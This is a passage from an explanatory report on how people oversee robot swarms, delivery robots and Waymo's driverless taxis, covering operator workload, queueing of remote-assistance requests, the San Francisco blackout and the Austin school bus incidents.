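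One commander described another occasion when the robots' positions reached the display at least half a minute late. The team kept giving orders even though they knew that neither the display nor the dispatcher had accurate information. "We were flying blind," the commander said. In the final session, a commander ordered five drones to disable a fortified target that required several robots at once, but only one took off.

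A swarm can tolerate some of these losses because another drone can survey a building if the first one crashes. But spare robots protect a mission much better against independent failures than against a cause that affects many robots together, and the drones that fell on 17 November were the same model and flying in the same wind.

### The people around the commander

The commander was normally the only person giving orders to the robots, but the swarm needed many other people to lay out the robots, change batteries, watch for safety hazards, and run the dispatcher. After drones had landed, someone walked through the launch area with a Bluetooth device to revive the disabled ones. A teammate also told the commander which plans and tactics to start, so at least some of the decisions about goals came from someone else. Both commanders said that talking to teammates added to their workload.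 The exercise supports the claim that one person can issue a swarm's orders, but it provides much less evidence about whether one person could run the whole operation.

Both commanders had also helped develop the system. They had worked on the project since 2017 and spent three to eight hours a week with the interface. Their results show what is possible for experts, and a newly trained soldier or firefighter might do considerably worse. The commanders could not change the plans from inside the headset. One commander found that the plans took little work to use but worried at the start of each mission, because pressing the wrong button could have very bad consequences.

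The tags also made the mission easier, because reading one correctly immediately showed whether a robot had found a civilian or an enemy. Recognising real people and objects would produce more errors, which Adams and colleagues expect could add to the commander's workload. The team had tried live video in earlier exercises but found it little use outdoors, because the images were poor and the network had limited capacity. Without video, a commander has no easy way to check a robot's reports, and automation bias becomes harder to avoid.

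Two people shared the command in the final session, one taking the west side of the team's area and the other the east. The west commander felt that the workload had gone down, and trusted the other to manage the east. The east commander felt that it had gone up, partly because it was sometimes hard to tell whose order had caused something near the boundary. The system's log did not record which commander had issued a tactic, so nobody could have settled this afterwards from the log alone.

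### Sudden changes in swarm size

A swarm can shrink quickly when robots fail, and grow again when the team sends out replacements. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, tested how such changes affect a person watching the swarm. In two online studies, a total of 34 participants watched seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones crossing a map. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and participants then had to name its colour and rate their workload from 1 to 7.

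People tended to rate their workload higher when the number of drones had dropped slightly since the previous clip than when it had stayed the same. After a slight rise, they rated it the same or lower. Accuracy changed little in either case. Hunt and colleagues suggest that effort from the larger swarm carries over after a small drop, while a small rise eases people in. When the number changed by eight or more, this workload pattern disappeared, but accuracy fell after increases and improved after decreases. The researchers think a big change may make people start afresh mentally.

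A simpler possible explanation for the small changes is that people partly base each rating on the one before. This would make ratings too high after a drop and too low after a rise, even if no effort carried over. Either way, the differences were modest, and participants only watched short clips without giving any orders. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that software could do most of this kind of monitoring and leave people to assign tasks and deal with new problems. Their advice to add robots gradually where possible seems reasonable, but a commander can't control when wind brings down a dozen drones.

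### Following the mission but losing the robots

FleetScape, the mixed-reality display for inspection drones, is also built around a sand table. Xu and colleagues asked pilots about individual drones and about the mission as a whole, for example which building the drones would finish next. With larger fleets, pilots did much worse on the questions about individual drones, but their scores on the mission questions fell only from 0.76 with five drones to 0.71 with ten and 0.70 with fifteen. They could still follow the work fairly well after they had begun to lose track of which drones were in trouble. The result is only suggestive because the study had just six pilots, but it fits the distinction between command and oversight, since a good overview may help more with setting goals than with noticing that one drone is failing.

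With five drones, the pilots had time to redirect individual ones to finish a building sooner, but with fifteen they mostly left the drones alone and responded to alerts. Their average workload rating rose from 4.2 to 6.3 on a ten-point scale. An early version of the display automatically centred on the selected drone and followed it. Pilots complained that they lost sight of the rest of the mission, so Xu and colleagues replaced this with a gentler zoom. Two pilots asked for a way to group the drones by building, much as the OFFSET display grouped robots by task.

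Other designers want operators to work almost entirely with missions. In *HECTOR* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), the operator can add or cancel a mission, change its priority or deadline, and assign particular robots to it if necessary. Software forms the teams and divides up the work. In one simulated case, 80 robots completed 30 tasks made up of 450 subtasks. An operator who thinks in terms of the 30 tasks has far less to decide, but depends on the software to report when a subtask has gone wrong.

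### Misread orders

Menus limit a commander to the orders that designers foresaw, and finding the right one takes time. Drawing or speaking an order can be quicker, but the software may misinterpret it. The second OFFSET team used both drawing and speech. One operator drew a symbol on a tablet map, and the software matched it to a tactic. Another operator wore an augmented-reality headset in the field and could draw in the air, or pinch a building between two fingers and say the name of a tactic.

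Williamson and colleagues found that the software almost always recognised the main operators' gestures, which the team had used to train it, but often chose the wrong tactic or none for visitors. People who gestured while talking could trigger commands by accident, because the headset constantly tracked their hands. One user drew in the wrong place and found a tactic at their feet.

The operator could catch such mistakes on the tablet, which replaced the drawing with an icon that could be moved, edited or erased before pressing "Execute Now". A tactic drawn in the air with the headset started with default settings as soon as the software had worked out its location. The headset was faster, but its gestures were more prone to error and the operator had less chance to correct them before the tactic started.

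Language models could let a commander give orders in ordinary sentences. *Drone-Megaddon 2026* (Krishnan and Ting, 2026) proposes a system in which one model turns the operator's words into a short list of standard commands, using the map and the operator's selection of drones. A second model finds things the operator mentions, such as a red car, in a drone's video. A third component gives each drone its own destination. Keeping these jobs separate would make it easier to tell whether a mistake came from the language, the vision or the coordination. Krishnan and Ting have not yet tested the design, but its last component addresses a problem in the system they built in 2014. When an operator sent several drones to one point on the map, the software interpreted the order correctly but sent every drone to exactly the same coordinates, and they collided.

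Automatic checks can stop some bad orders. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model only translates what the operator wants, and a separate program can refuse any action that breaks a fixed limit. The program could block an order to fly into closed airspace, for example. It would not detect the error if the operator said "the north building" and the language model translated this as "the south building", because surveying either one is allowed.

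Such a mistake with one robot sends only that robot to the wrong place, but on the visitors' day at Fort Campbell, the commander issued a single tactic meant for nearly sixty. Misreading that order would have sent most of the swarm to the wrong part of town at once and used up much of its battery life before anyone could send it back. None of the robots would have shown a fault, since each would have been doing what the dispatcher told it to do.

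Commanding by group makes it practical to approve orders in advance. An operator who could not keep up with separate requests from every robot can still spend ten seconds checking each of eight tactics before ninety robots take off. For this check, the software should show on the map which robots will go where. If it only repeats the operator's words, the order will look right even when the software has misinterpreted it.

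## Working robots that call a person for help

Robots in warehouses and on pavements mostly repeat one kind of job, so they need few new orders. A person helps when a robot stops or its software signals a problem. One person can support many robots this way, provided that the robots call for help when they need it and not otherwise.

Woowa Brothers, which runs the South Korean delivery app Baemin, has more than twenty delivery robots working around one of its shops in Seoul. At the start, in February 2025, one operator could oversee only two or three robots, according to *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* (Lee, 2026). One operator can now oversee more than twenty, about the whole fleet. Operators used to watch every robot continuously, but the monitoring system now gives them a specific task only when a robot needs intervention.

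The 99.2% figure comes from the company's own announcement and is the share of distance the robots drive without human help. They drive more than 7,000 kilometres a month by themselves, which leaves roughly 56 kilometres with human help. The figure doesn't measure how busy the operator is, because a robot waiting ten minutes at a kerb covers no distance. The company also reported that interventions per delivery had fallen to about an eighth of their initial level, which is better evidence of a lighter workload.

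### Choosing which robot to help

When several robots need help at once, there has to be a way to decide which robot gets it first. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *Fleet-DAgger* for robots that also learn from the help they receive, a setting they call interactive fleet learning. All the robots run the same policy, the learned program that turns sensor readings into movements, so correcting one robot can improve the whole fleet.

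Their method repeats four steps:

1. The software gives every robot a priority score. Robots that have failed and can't continue, such as a walking robot that has fallen over, come first. Robots whose policy is uncertain come next, followed by robots at high risk of failing soon.
2. Anyone already helping a robot stays for a minimum time, and for longer if the robot still has high priority. Anyone free goes to the highest-scoring robot that has no helper.
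3. The person resets the robot if it has failed, and otherwise steers it by remote control.
4. The software adds the person's steering to the training data and updates the shared policy.

To estimate uncertainty, the software trains several neural networks on different samples of the data and measures how much their proposed movements differ. Another network, trained on records of earlier failures, estimates risk. At first, the method leaves failed robots where they are, because the policy is still so poor that they would soon fail again, and people can teach it more by steering the others.

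Hoque and colleagues judged the results by the return on human effort. For M people and N robots, this is:

return on human effort = (M / N) × total reward / (1 + total human time)

In their experiments, each completed task earned one point of reward. If ten people spend 199 units of time helping 100 robots complete 1,000 tasks, the return is 0.1 × 1,000 / 200, or 0.5. If an improved policy cuts that time to 99 units, the return doubles to 1. The formula has no separate penalty for harm, so a robot that drops a parcel scores the same as one that hits a pedestrian. The researchers noted that a safety-critical fleet might aim to minimise failures instead.

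The 2022 experiments were mostly simulations of 100 robots, with ten trained programs standing in for the human supervisors. The robots learned to walk on two legs, to walk on four, or to turn a cube in a mechanical hand. The return on human effort was up to 8.8 times higher with the new ranking than with the alternatives. When one supervisor handled all 100 robots, it did little except reset them, because they failed faster than it could reset them.

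The ranking made less difference to what the robots learned. When the researchers later ran the trained fleets without remote steering, fleets trained with the new ranking completed 771 two-legged walks on average, compared with 746 for fleets whose helpers were assigned to robots at random. In the cube task, random assignment did better, with 7,360 successes to 6,033. The ranking seems to have been more useful for keeping the fleet working during training than for choosing the help that taught the robots most.

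The researchers also tried the method on four real robot arms that pushed cubes across a table, while two of them acted as supervisors. The new ranking performed only slightly better. One likely reason is that people choose freely between two equally good pushes, so the policy learned from them is uncertain which to use, and the robots request help they don't need. The method assumes that people understand each robot's situation perfectly and can switch between robots instantly, which real operators can't do.

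### Two people and twelve robots

In *HELP*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divided the human work between two specialists at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, who together supervised twelve robots. The floor operator walks among the robots, puts objects back in place, and presses a key on a portable keyboard when a robot looks likely to fail. The teleoperator sits elsewhere with a virtual-reality headset and takes over that robot. Training a good teleoperator can take months, so it makes sense for that person to stay at the controls.

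A prediction model trained on the moments when the floor operator pressed the key can also request a takeover. The robots therefore don't have to recognise every problem themselves, because someone who knows how they usually fail is watching.

After each round, software cut the recordings of the robots' own attempts into pieces. It kept the parts that made progress or recovered from a mistake, and discarded idle periods and the mistakes themselves. The researchers then trained the policy on these pieces together with the human rescues. After one round for the stirrer task and two for the others, the robots had improved considerably:

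| Task | Success rate before | Success rate after | Completed per hour before | Completed per hour after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a beaker in a refrigerator | 20% | 80% | 10 | 42 |
| Load a plate into a laboratory reader | 30% | 90% | 13 | 42 |
| Move four test tubes | 35% | 95% | 14 | 37 |
| Put a stir bar in a beaker and place it on a stirrer | 55% | 90% | 66 | 112 |

In the first round, the robots became more successful but slower at three of the tasks, because they had learned to recover from mistakes without learning to avoid them. Zhai and colleagues also trained versions on the same number of human rescues but without the edited recordings. The full method raised success rates by 1.5 to 3 times as much as training without those recordings. Both methods used the same two people and twelve robots, so the comparison is evidence that editing the recordings helped. It can't show how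 much the division of labour helped, or whether two people could have handled twenty robots.

Twelve robots may already be a lot at these failure rates. A robot that completes the refrigerator task 42 times an hour with 80% success also fails about ten times an hour. Twelve working without a break would fail about 126 times an hour, or more than twice a minute. A laboratory that wants failures to learn from can accept this rate, but a delivery company could hardly tolerate it.

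### Average load and simultaneous calls

One person can oversee many more robots when each robot calls for help less often. In *Reverse to Advance*, Qiao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm on hard tasks by recording the easy reverse task and playing the recording backwards. For example, a reversed recording of the arm pulling a disk off a rod shows roughly how to put one on. The arm alternates between the two tasks, so each attempt normally sets up the next. If the arm fails to restore the starting position, it stops and an operator restores it by hand.

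The researchers used the times from one robot to estimate the load on an operator with N robots:

operator load = N × intervention time / autonomous time

| Task | Autonomous time | Intervention time | Load with ten robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disk | 2,472 s | 21 s | 8.5% |
| Mouse | 1,909 s | 45 s | 23.6% |
| Test tube | 1,365 s | 42 s | 30.8% |
| Brush | 1,030 s | 23 s | 22.3% |

Operators tend to perform worse when their load is above 70%, and even the highest load is well below that. By this formula, an operator would reach 70% with about 22 test-tube robots.

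But Qiao and colleagues did not test ten robots together, and they point out that the averages put no limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times. Suppose ten robots each call once an hour and each call takes 30 seconds. The operator is busy for five minutes of the hour, a load of 8.3%, however the calls are timed. No robot waits if the calls come at least 30 seconds apart, but if all ten come at once, the last robot waits four and a half minutes.

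Some calls overlap by chance. If ten test-tube robots called at random, the operator would already be busy for about a quarter of the calls. Shared causes are a worse problem, because a rainstorm or a network fault can stop many robots at once. The robots also run the same policy, so new roadworks that confuse one will probably confuse the next one that arrives. A company that bases its staffing on average demand will have too few people at these times.

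How much the waiting matters depends on the robot. An arm at a bench can pause while the others keep working, as Qiao and colleagues propose. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) note in *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* that a humanoid has to keep its balance even when its connection drops, so it can't leave that job to a distant computer or person. They expect some factories to have hundreds of humanoids, and service providers to manage many more across homes and workplaces. A home has no floor operator, so if a robot falls over or drops a glass out of its reach, a remote operator may be able to do little except ask the householder to help.

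### When a question is worth the interruption

A robot that has failed could try to fix the problem itself or ask a person what went wrong. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, worked out which is cheaper. In their example, a correct repair costs 1 unit, a wrong one costs 11 including the work of undoing it, and a question costs 3. The person gives the right answer 80% of the time, an unhelpful one 15% of the time, and a wrong one 5% of the time. After an unhelpful answer, the robot relies on its own diagnosis. If that diagnosis is right with probability *p*, the expected costs are:

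acting = *p* + 11(1 − *p*) = 11 − 10*p*

asking = 3 + 0.8 + 0.15(11 − 10*p*) + 0.05 × 11 = 6 − 1.5*p*

Asking and acting have the same expected loss when *p*, the probability that the robot is right, is about 0.59. A robot that is right 40% of the time should ask, because the expected loss is 5.4 if it asks and 7 if it acts. If it is right 80% of the time, it should act, since that lowers the expected loss from 4.8 to 3.

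The fleet's owner partly controls the penalty for asking a question. An operator with more robots has less time for each, so every interruption is more disruptive. If the penalty rises from 3 to 6, the threshold for acting alone falls to about 0.24, and the robot that is right only 40% of the time should now act on its own. Adding robots can therefore make it rational for each one to call less, even though none has become more reliable. If a wrong action could injure someone, its penalty should be far higher than 11, and the robot should ask much more readily.

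Pathak and Krishna then gave this choice to six openly available vision-language models, which can answer questions about images, using simulated failures with known causes. From camera images alone, none of the models diagnosed failures better than always guessing the most common cause, and their stated confidence was unrelated to whether they were right. The models did not change how often they asked a person when the penalty for asking changed fourfold.

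Some of the models' apparent caution came from the order of the answer options. In three of six cases, the models answered "cannot be determined" 78% to 100% of the time when that option was last in the list, but at most 6% of the time when it was first. An owner who tested them only with that option last might have thought these models were good at recognising their limits.

Part of the problem was that the images lacked information. When an object slipped from the gripper, a simple classifier could identify the cause 99% of the time from force measurements, but no method exceeded 55% from images. Four of the six models beat the guessing rule once they received the force data as text. A robot may therefore do better to check its other sensors before interrupting anyone. Asking a person also worked, and the models that did so were then right 70% to 81% of the time, about as often as the scripted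 answers they received were right.

Pathak and Krishna recommend using measured accuracy and stated costs to decide when a robot should ask for help. A company would test how often its robot correctly diagnoses each type of failure, and have it call a person for any type where that rate is below the threshold. The models they tested were fairly small. Stronger models may diagnose failures better, but companies would still need to measure this.

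### Robots that are wrong and do not call

A robot can decide whether to act or ask for help only after its software has detected a failure. An arm that misses an object may carry on as if it were holding it. In *CalVLA*, Godwin (2026) tested whether low confidence could reveal such failures. The robot's control model assigns a probability to each possible movement, and Godwin used the probability of the chosen movement as the model's confidence.

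The simulated robot failed in 42 of 100 test attempts, and its confidence was not a useful warning of failure. In randomly chosen pairs of one failed and one successful attempt, confidence was lower for the failed attempt only 45% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss. A fleet that called for help whenever confidence was low would have sent its operator to robots that didn't need help about as often as to robots that did.

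Godwin then trained the model to be less confident during attempts that would fail. This raised the figure to 74%, which means confidence still ranked about one pair in four in the wrong order. The robot's success rate fell from 58% to 55%. A small separate detector that left the robot's behaviour unchanged reached 64%, and the difference between the two methods could be due to chance.

The priority score of Hoque and colleagues can also miss a robot that needs help. Networks trained on similar data can all make the same mistake, and because they agree, the measured uncertainty is low. The risk estimate for the cube task started from records of only 47 failures, so it may not detect a new kind of failure. A robot with a score of zero gets no help even when a person is free.

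Something similar may have happened on a pavement in Los Angeles. *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* (Rojas, 2026) describes a video in which a Serve Robotics robot repeatedly bumped into a man's mobility scooter. The company said that nobody was controlling the robot remotely. The robot's safety system was supposed to predict where pedestrians would go and give way to them, but had made it obstruct the man instead. Nothing obvious would prompt a robot to call a person for help while it is following its safety routine.

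Falling intervention rates are hard to interpret. Serve Robotics reported in December 2026 that new software had cut interventions by a third. In Seoul, operators who watched two or three robots continuously could stop a robot that hadn't signalled its mistake. An operator who sees only the robots that the system selects can't do this, so part of the fall to an eighth may reflect mistakes that people no longer see.

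Most of the improvement in Seoul is probably real. Between March 2025 and October 2026, the average trip became 17% longer while the time from dispatch to pickup fell by 17%, which would be unlikely if robots were often stuck without anyone noticing. But these figures don't capture safety problems that cause no delay, such as a robot passing too close to a child.

An operator with time to spare could check on robots that have not called. If an operator with twenty robots spent half of every hour on random checks, they would see each robot for a minute and a half per hour, or 2.5% of the time, which is far too little to catch most mistakes as they happen. Over a month of 14-hour days, though, the checks would add up to about 210 hours of observation, enough to estimate how often the robots make common mistakes without calling. Very rare mistakes would probably still go unseen.

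## Remote assistance for Waymo's driverless taxis

Waymo, a driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, uses human help much as the delivery-robot firm in Seoul does. Each car drives itself and contacts a person when it meets something ambiguous. The person gives remote assistance, advising the car while it keeps control of its own movement. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 people were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars that provided over 400,000 rides a week.

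That is about 43 cars per person, far above the fan-out figures from the laboratory. DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, reported that the fleet had grown to about 4,000 cars by October and that Waymo planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. The latest public staffing figure is from February. If Waymo kept 70 people on duty, there would be 57 cars per person now and 286 at the end of 2027.

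### How a car asks for advice

Ryan McNamara (2026), Waymo's head of operations, described the procedure in a letter to US senator Edward Markey. A car sends a request when it meets an ambiguous situation, sometimes even when it could confidently continue by itself. Software passes the request to an available assistant with the right certification. The assistant might check whether the cabin is clean, answer a question about the scene, or suggest a path around an obstacle. The car then decides whether to use the advice, and the assistant returns to a general pool to wait for a request from another car.

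The exchange takes seconds on average, and in the vast majority of cases the car has resolved the issue itself before the answer arrives. The car can also reject advice or delay acting on it. McNamara cited a video in which an assistant suggested a route and the car waited because a cyclist was about to cross that route.

About half of the assistants work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. A more senior team, based only in the United States, deals with collisions, police and towing.

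None of these people watches a car continuously, and they can't help in an emergency that lasts a second or two. In January 2026 a Waymo travelling at 17 miles per hour in Santa Monica braked but still hit a child, who reported minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found that an assistant in Michigan called 911 after the collision and later directed the car to the kerb.

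### A queue with invented rates

Waymo does not disclose how often its cars send requests for help or exactly how long a response takes, so the request rate and response time in this example are invented. Suppose each of 3,000 cars sends one request an hour, and each request takes an assistant 30 seconds. That is 90,000 seconds of work per hour, which occupies 25 people.

If the requests are independent, the number of busy assistants will usually stay between about 15 and 35, and all 70 will practically never be busy at once. Without a shared pool, if each assistant had 43 cars of their own, each would be busy 36% of the time, so a car would often have to wait for its own assistant while dozens of others were idle.

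At three requests per car per hour, answering them all would take 75 people. Seventy people could answer only 8,400 of the 9,000 requests sent each hour, so the backlog would grow by 600 an hour. After the first hour, a new request would wait more than four minutes. If cars stand still and send no new requests while they wait, the backlog eventually levels off with part of the fleet stopped.

A single cause that affects many cars at once can produce this kind of overload even when most of the fleet is operating normally. Suppose 800 of the 3,000 cars are in an area where something unusual makes each of them stop and request help after every five minutes of driving, while the other 2,200 still request it once an hour. Demand rises to 11,800 requests an hour, and the queue lengthens until enough cars are standing still to bring demand down to 8,400. Each request then waits about two minutes,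 and about a third of the cars in the area are stationary at any moment.

If the unusual situation also doubles the time each answer takes, from 30 seconds to a minute, the wait grows more than sixfold, to nearly fourteen minutes, because the assistants had no spare capacity. About three quarters of the cars in the area are then stationary. The pool of available assistants may also be smaller than the total, since only those with the right certification can take a given request.

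### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait at the junction until someone answers. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, when its fleet was smaller.

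Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the service. The first traffic signals failed at around noon, and for some hours the cars handled them without notable trouble. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests began to rise far above their usual level, and answers took longer than normal. Some of the cars blocked already congested junctions while waiting for an answer. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended the service and began parking the cars or calling them back to their depots.

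Waymo's filing lists 1,593 "stoppage events", which the commission defines as stops of at least two minutes in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. Only 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area at any time between noon and 11 pm, so the average was nearly two stops per car. News reports and officials have often said that about 1,500 cars stalled, which mistakes the number of stops for the number of cars. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), for example, wrote of over 1,500 robotaxis stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes.

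In over 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to fetch it in the rest. This agrees with SFCTA's count of 63 manual retrievals, just under 4% of the 1,593 stops. Waymo points out that the total also includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and that some of the retrieved cars were parked out of the way. It is therefore uncertain how many cars blocked traffic and for how long.

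The public figures don't fit with 70 people giving 30-second answers. Waymo wrote in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if 7,000 crossings had each needed a 30-second answer, 70 people could have given them all in 50 minutes. Either the answers took much longer, far fewer people were available, or the cars sent many requests besides those that led to successful crossings. Probably more than one of these was true. Without the real rates, nobody outside the company can tell whether it mainly needed more staff, quicker tools or fewer requests.

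The overload also affected people trying to get the cars moved. A 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for emergency services, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the city's emergency management chief counted 31 calls to that hotline. SFCTA lists at least three cars that directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation.

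When a single car's software can't resolve a situation, stopping is usually the cautious choice, much like the automatic shutdown that Bainbridge recommended. Stopping protects the car's own passengers fairly well, but it can endanger a patient in an ambulance stuck behind the car, and the risk to other people grows with the number of cars that stop in the same neighbourhood.

### Fewer questions or more people

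Waymo has since changed how it handles blackouts. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert, so that managers can act sooner. Staff can also mark a region as without power, which gives the cars more context so that they request fewer confirmations. At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo's representatives apologised for the disruption and described more training for hotline staff and a way of ranking problems by urgency, as SFCTA reports.

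Marking the region deals directly with the cause of the queue and is much cheaper than keeping hundreds of extra people on call. People also check fewer crossings as a result. This is probably a good trade for dark signals, since the cars had crossed thousands of them successfully. However, someone has to anticipate each shared cause or recognise it quickly when it happens.

Within a year, Waymo cars were involved in traffic jams with other causes. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) describes gridlock involving Waymo cars during the Fourth of July celebrations, after which the mayor asked for statewide standards for big events and emergencies. In November, several cars caused traffic jams because they could not get through flooded streets in a storm, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis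 get stuck*. More assistants might not have helped with the flooding, because a car that can't drive through water stays stuck even when an assistant answers its request.

The city wants requirements that would apply whatever the cause. The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA) accepted that the blackout's effect on emergency crews is hard to measure, but argued that preparing for the next emergency matters more than determining exactly what each car did. Its proposed requirements would increase with fleet size. The example above supports this, because a larger fleet would have more cars in the same blackout, all sending requests for remote assistance at once.

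In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Missy Cummings, who co-wrote the version of the fan-out formula that includes waiting time, similarly called for federal rules that guarantee backup remote staff in a catastrophic failure. Philip Koopman, a self-driving car safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, wanted regulators to require companies to prove they could handle an earthquake. An earthquake might also damage the phone network that connects the cars to their assistants. Backup staff would then be of little use, and the cars would have to get out of the way by themselves.

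Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, described another option in its own letter to Markey. It monitors how busy its assistants are and, if necessary, makes fewer robotaxis available, as well as calling in more people or moving work to another centre. Limiting the number of cars keeps demand within what the staff can handle. But it works best before a crisis, because cars already out when traffic lights fail still have to return to their depots.

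Waymo told the commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues that needed new rules. It had at first refused to disclose the number of stalled vehicles, citing trade secrets (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). Three weeks later, it released the number of stops. At the March hearing, its representatives still would not say how long the cars had obstructed traffic, how many assistants the company had for its fleet, or when it would have enough capacity to respond faster.

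### A wrong answer in Austin

Prompt answers can also do harm. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how an automated vehicle passed a school bus in Austin, Texas, on the morning of 12 January 2026. The bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a bus showing these signals.

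An empty Waymo approaching a school bus from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars with human drivers then passed the bus. The Waymo sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and a fourth car passed while it waited. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus's extended stop arms. The car behind it followed, and nobody was hurt.

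The car had behaved correctly until it received the advice, so this case differs from automation bias, in which a person goes along with a machine's mistake. The NTSB has not yet explained why the assistant answered wrongly. The assistant had not been following the car and had to judge the scene within seconds. According to McNamara, Waymo measures its assistants on both correctness and handling time, and withdraws their certification at once if they make a mistake. The pressure to be quick can conflict with the pressure to be correct, and it is hard to know from outside which affects assistants more when they are busy.

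The Waymo car's ability to reject advice did not help either. A car can refuse a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there, so the protection is strong against advice that would cause an obvious collision. But when the car requests help because its own evidence is unclear, such as on whether a bus has active signals, it has little basis for rejecting a false answer.

Because a mistaken "No" could have killed a child, while a mistaken "Yes" would have delayed the empty car by perhaps a minute, Waymo could require a second assistant to confirm a "No" before the car moves. European law similarly requires two people to confirm a biometric match. This would take more staff time, but only for a small class of questions. Two people looking at the same poor image could still make the same mistake.

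The case was one of a series. Austin's school district documented 19 violations by Waymo cars, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Schools in Atlanta recorded six more. Waymo said it had finished updating its software in November 2025, but most of the incidents happened after that. On 9 November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began examining whether the fix was adequate in 2,895 cars.

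The NTSB has added an incident from 25 March 2026 to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. It has not yet published a probable cause for any of these cases. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take one to two years. St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, reports that Waymo says it has received no school bus citation since March. This suggests that later changes may have worked better.

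Sources also disagree on whether the cars were ever worse than human drivers. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) quotes Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, as saying that none of the incidents involved a collision and that the company was confident its cars did better around school buses than human drivers. Koopman roughly estimated that they broke the school bus rules perhaps ten times as often as human drivers. Five human drivers passed the bus on 12 January, so the human standard is not high. But much of the evidence comes from Austin, where the buses carry cameras that record violations. Elsewhere a car may pass a bus without anyone reporting it, including the assistants, because they don't watch the cars.

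### What the companies told Senator Markey

Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies in February 2026 how they use remote assistance. His office published the results in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. All seven companies refused to disclose how often people intervene.

The companies mostly called these figures trade secrets. May Mobility added that they would not be comparable between companies. Waymo argued that the number of requests is a poor measure of how well its cars drive, because the cars resolve most requests themselves. That is a fair objection to publishing this number alone, but Markey had also asked what share of the sessions changed a car's plan, which would have addressed it. The most useful figures for staffing would be the number of requests in the busiest hour and the time people took to answer them, but Waymo has published neither.

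Markey's office suspects that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy. Waymo's other figures imply a limit on how much help its cars can be getting. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, which is less than two minutes for each of the 400,000 weekly rides, even if every assistant is always busy. The fleet drives about ten miles per ride, including empty miles between passengers, so people can't be doing much of the driving. They could still be making a few important decisions, which take only seconds each.

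The companies also differ in how much control they give people. Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained person prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but as of February it had never used this tool outside training. Tesla lets its staff drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour as a last resort. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, said that nobody can drive Aurora's trucks remotely, and that a truck must remain safe even if no assistant responds, for example by pulling off the freeway.

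Markey's office focused particularly on latency, the time a signal takes to travel between the car and the assistant. Typical one-way figures ranged from 100 milliseconds at May Mobility to 300 at Motional, while Aurora and Tesla gave none. Waymo reported a median of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds could make remote driving dangerous, but states that no study or federal standard has set a limit for remote assistance.

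Latency is probably a smaller problem for Waymo than the wait for a free person. At 25 miles per hour, a car travels about a metre in an extra tenth of a second, and a car stopped at a dark traffic light doesn't move at all. On 20 December the cars waited for a free person, and some stops lasted at least two minutes, hundreds of times longer than any of these signal delays. Markey had asked for both the average and the worst-case time before a person begins to help, but Waymo answered only that the average was a matter of seconds.

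The report also used the Austin case to question whether cars really ignore dangerous advice, which seems justified. Its suggestion that latency or the lack of an American driving licence might explain the wrong answer is less convincing, because the assistant was in Michigan and the bus was standing still with its stop arms out. Markey asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's practices and said he was preparing legislation, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

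### The crash record

Waymo's main defence is that its cars crash less. In his letter, McNamara reported that over their first 127 million miles without a human driver, they were in 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. This is the company's own comparison, but a difference that large over that many miles would be hard to explain by chance.

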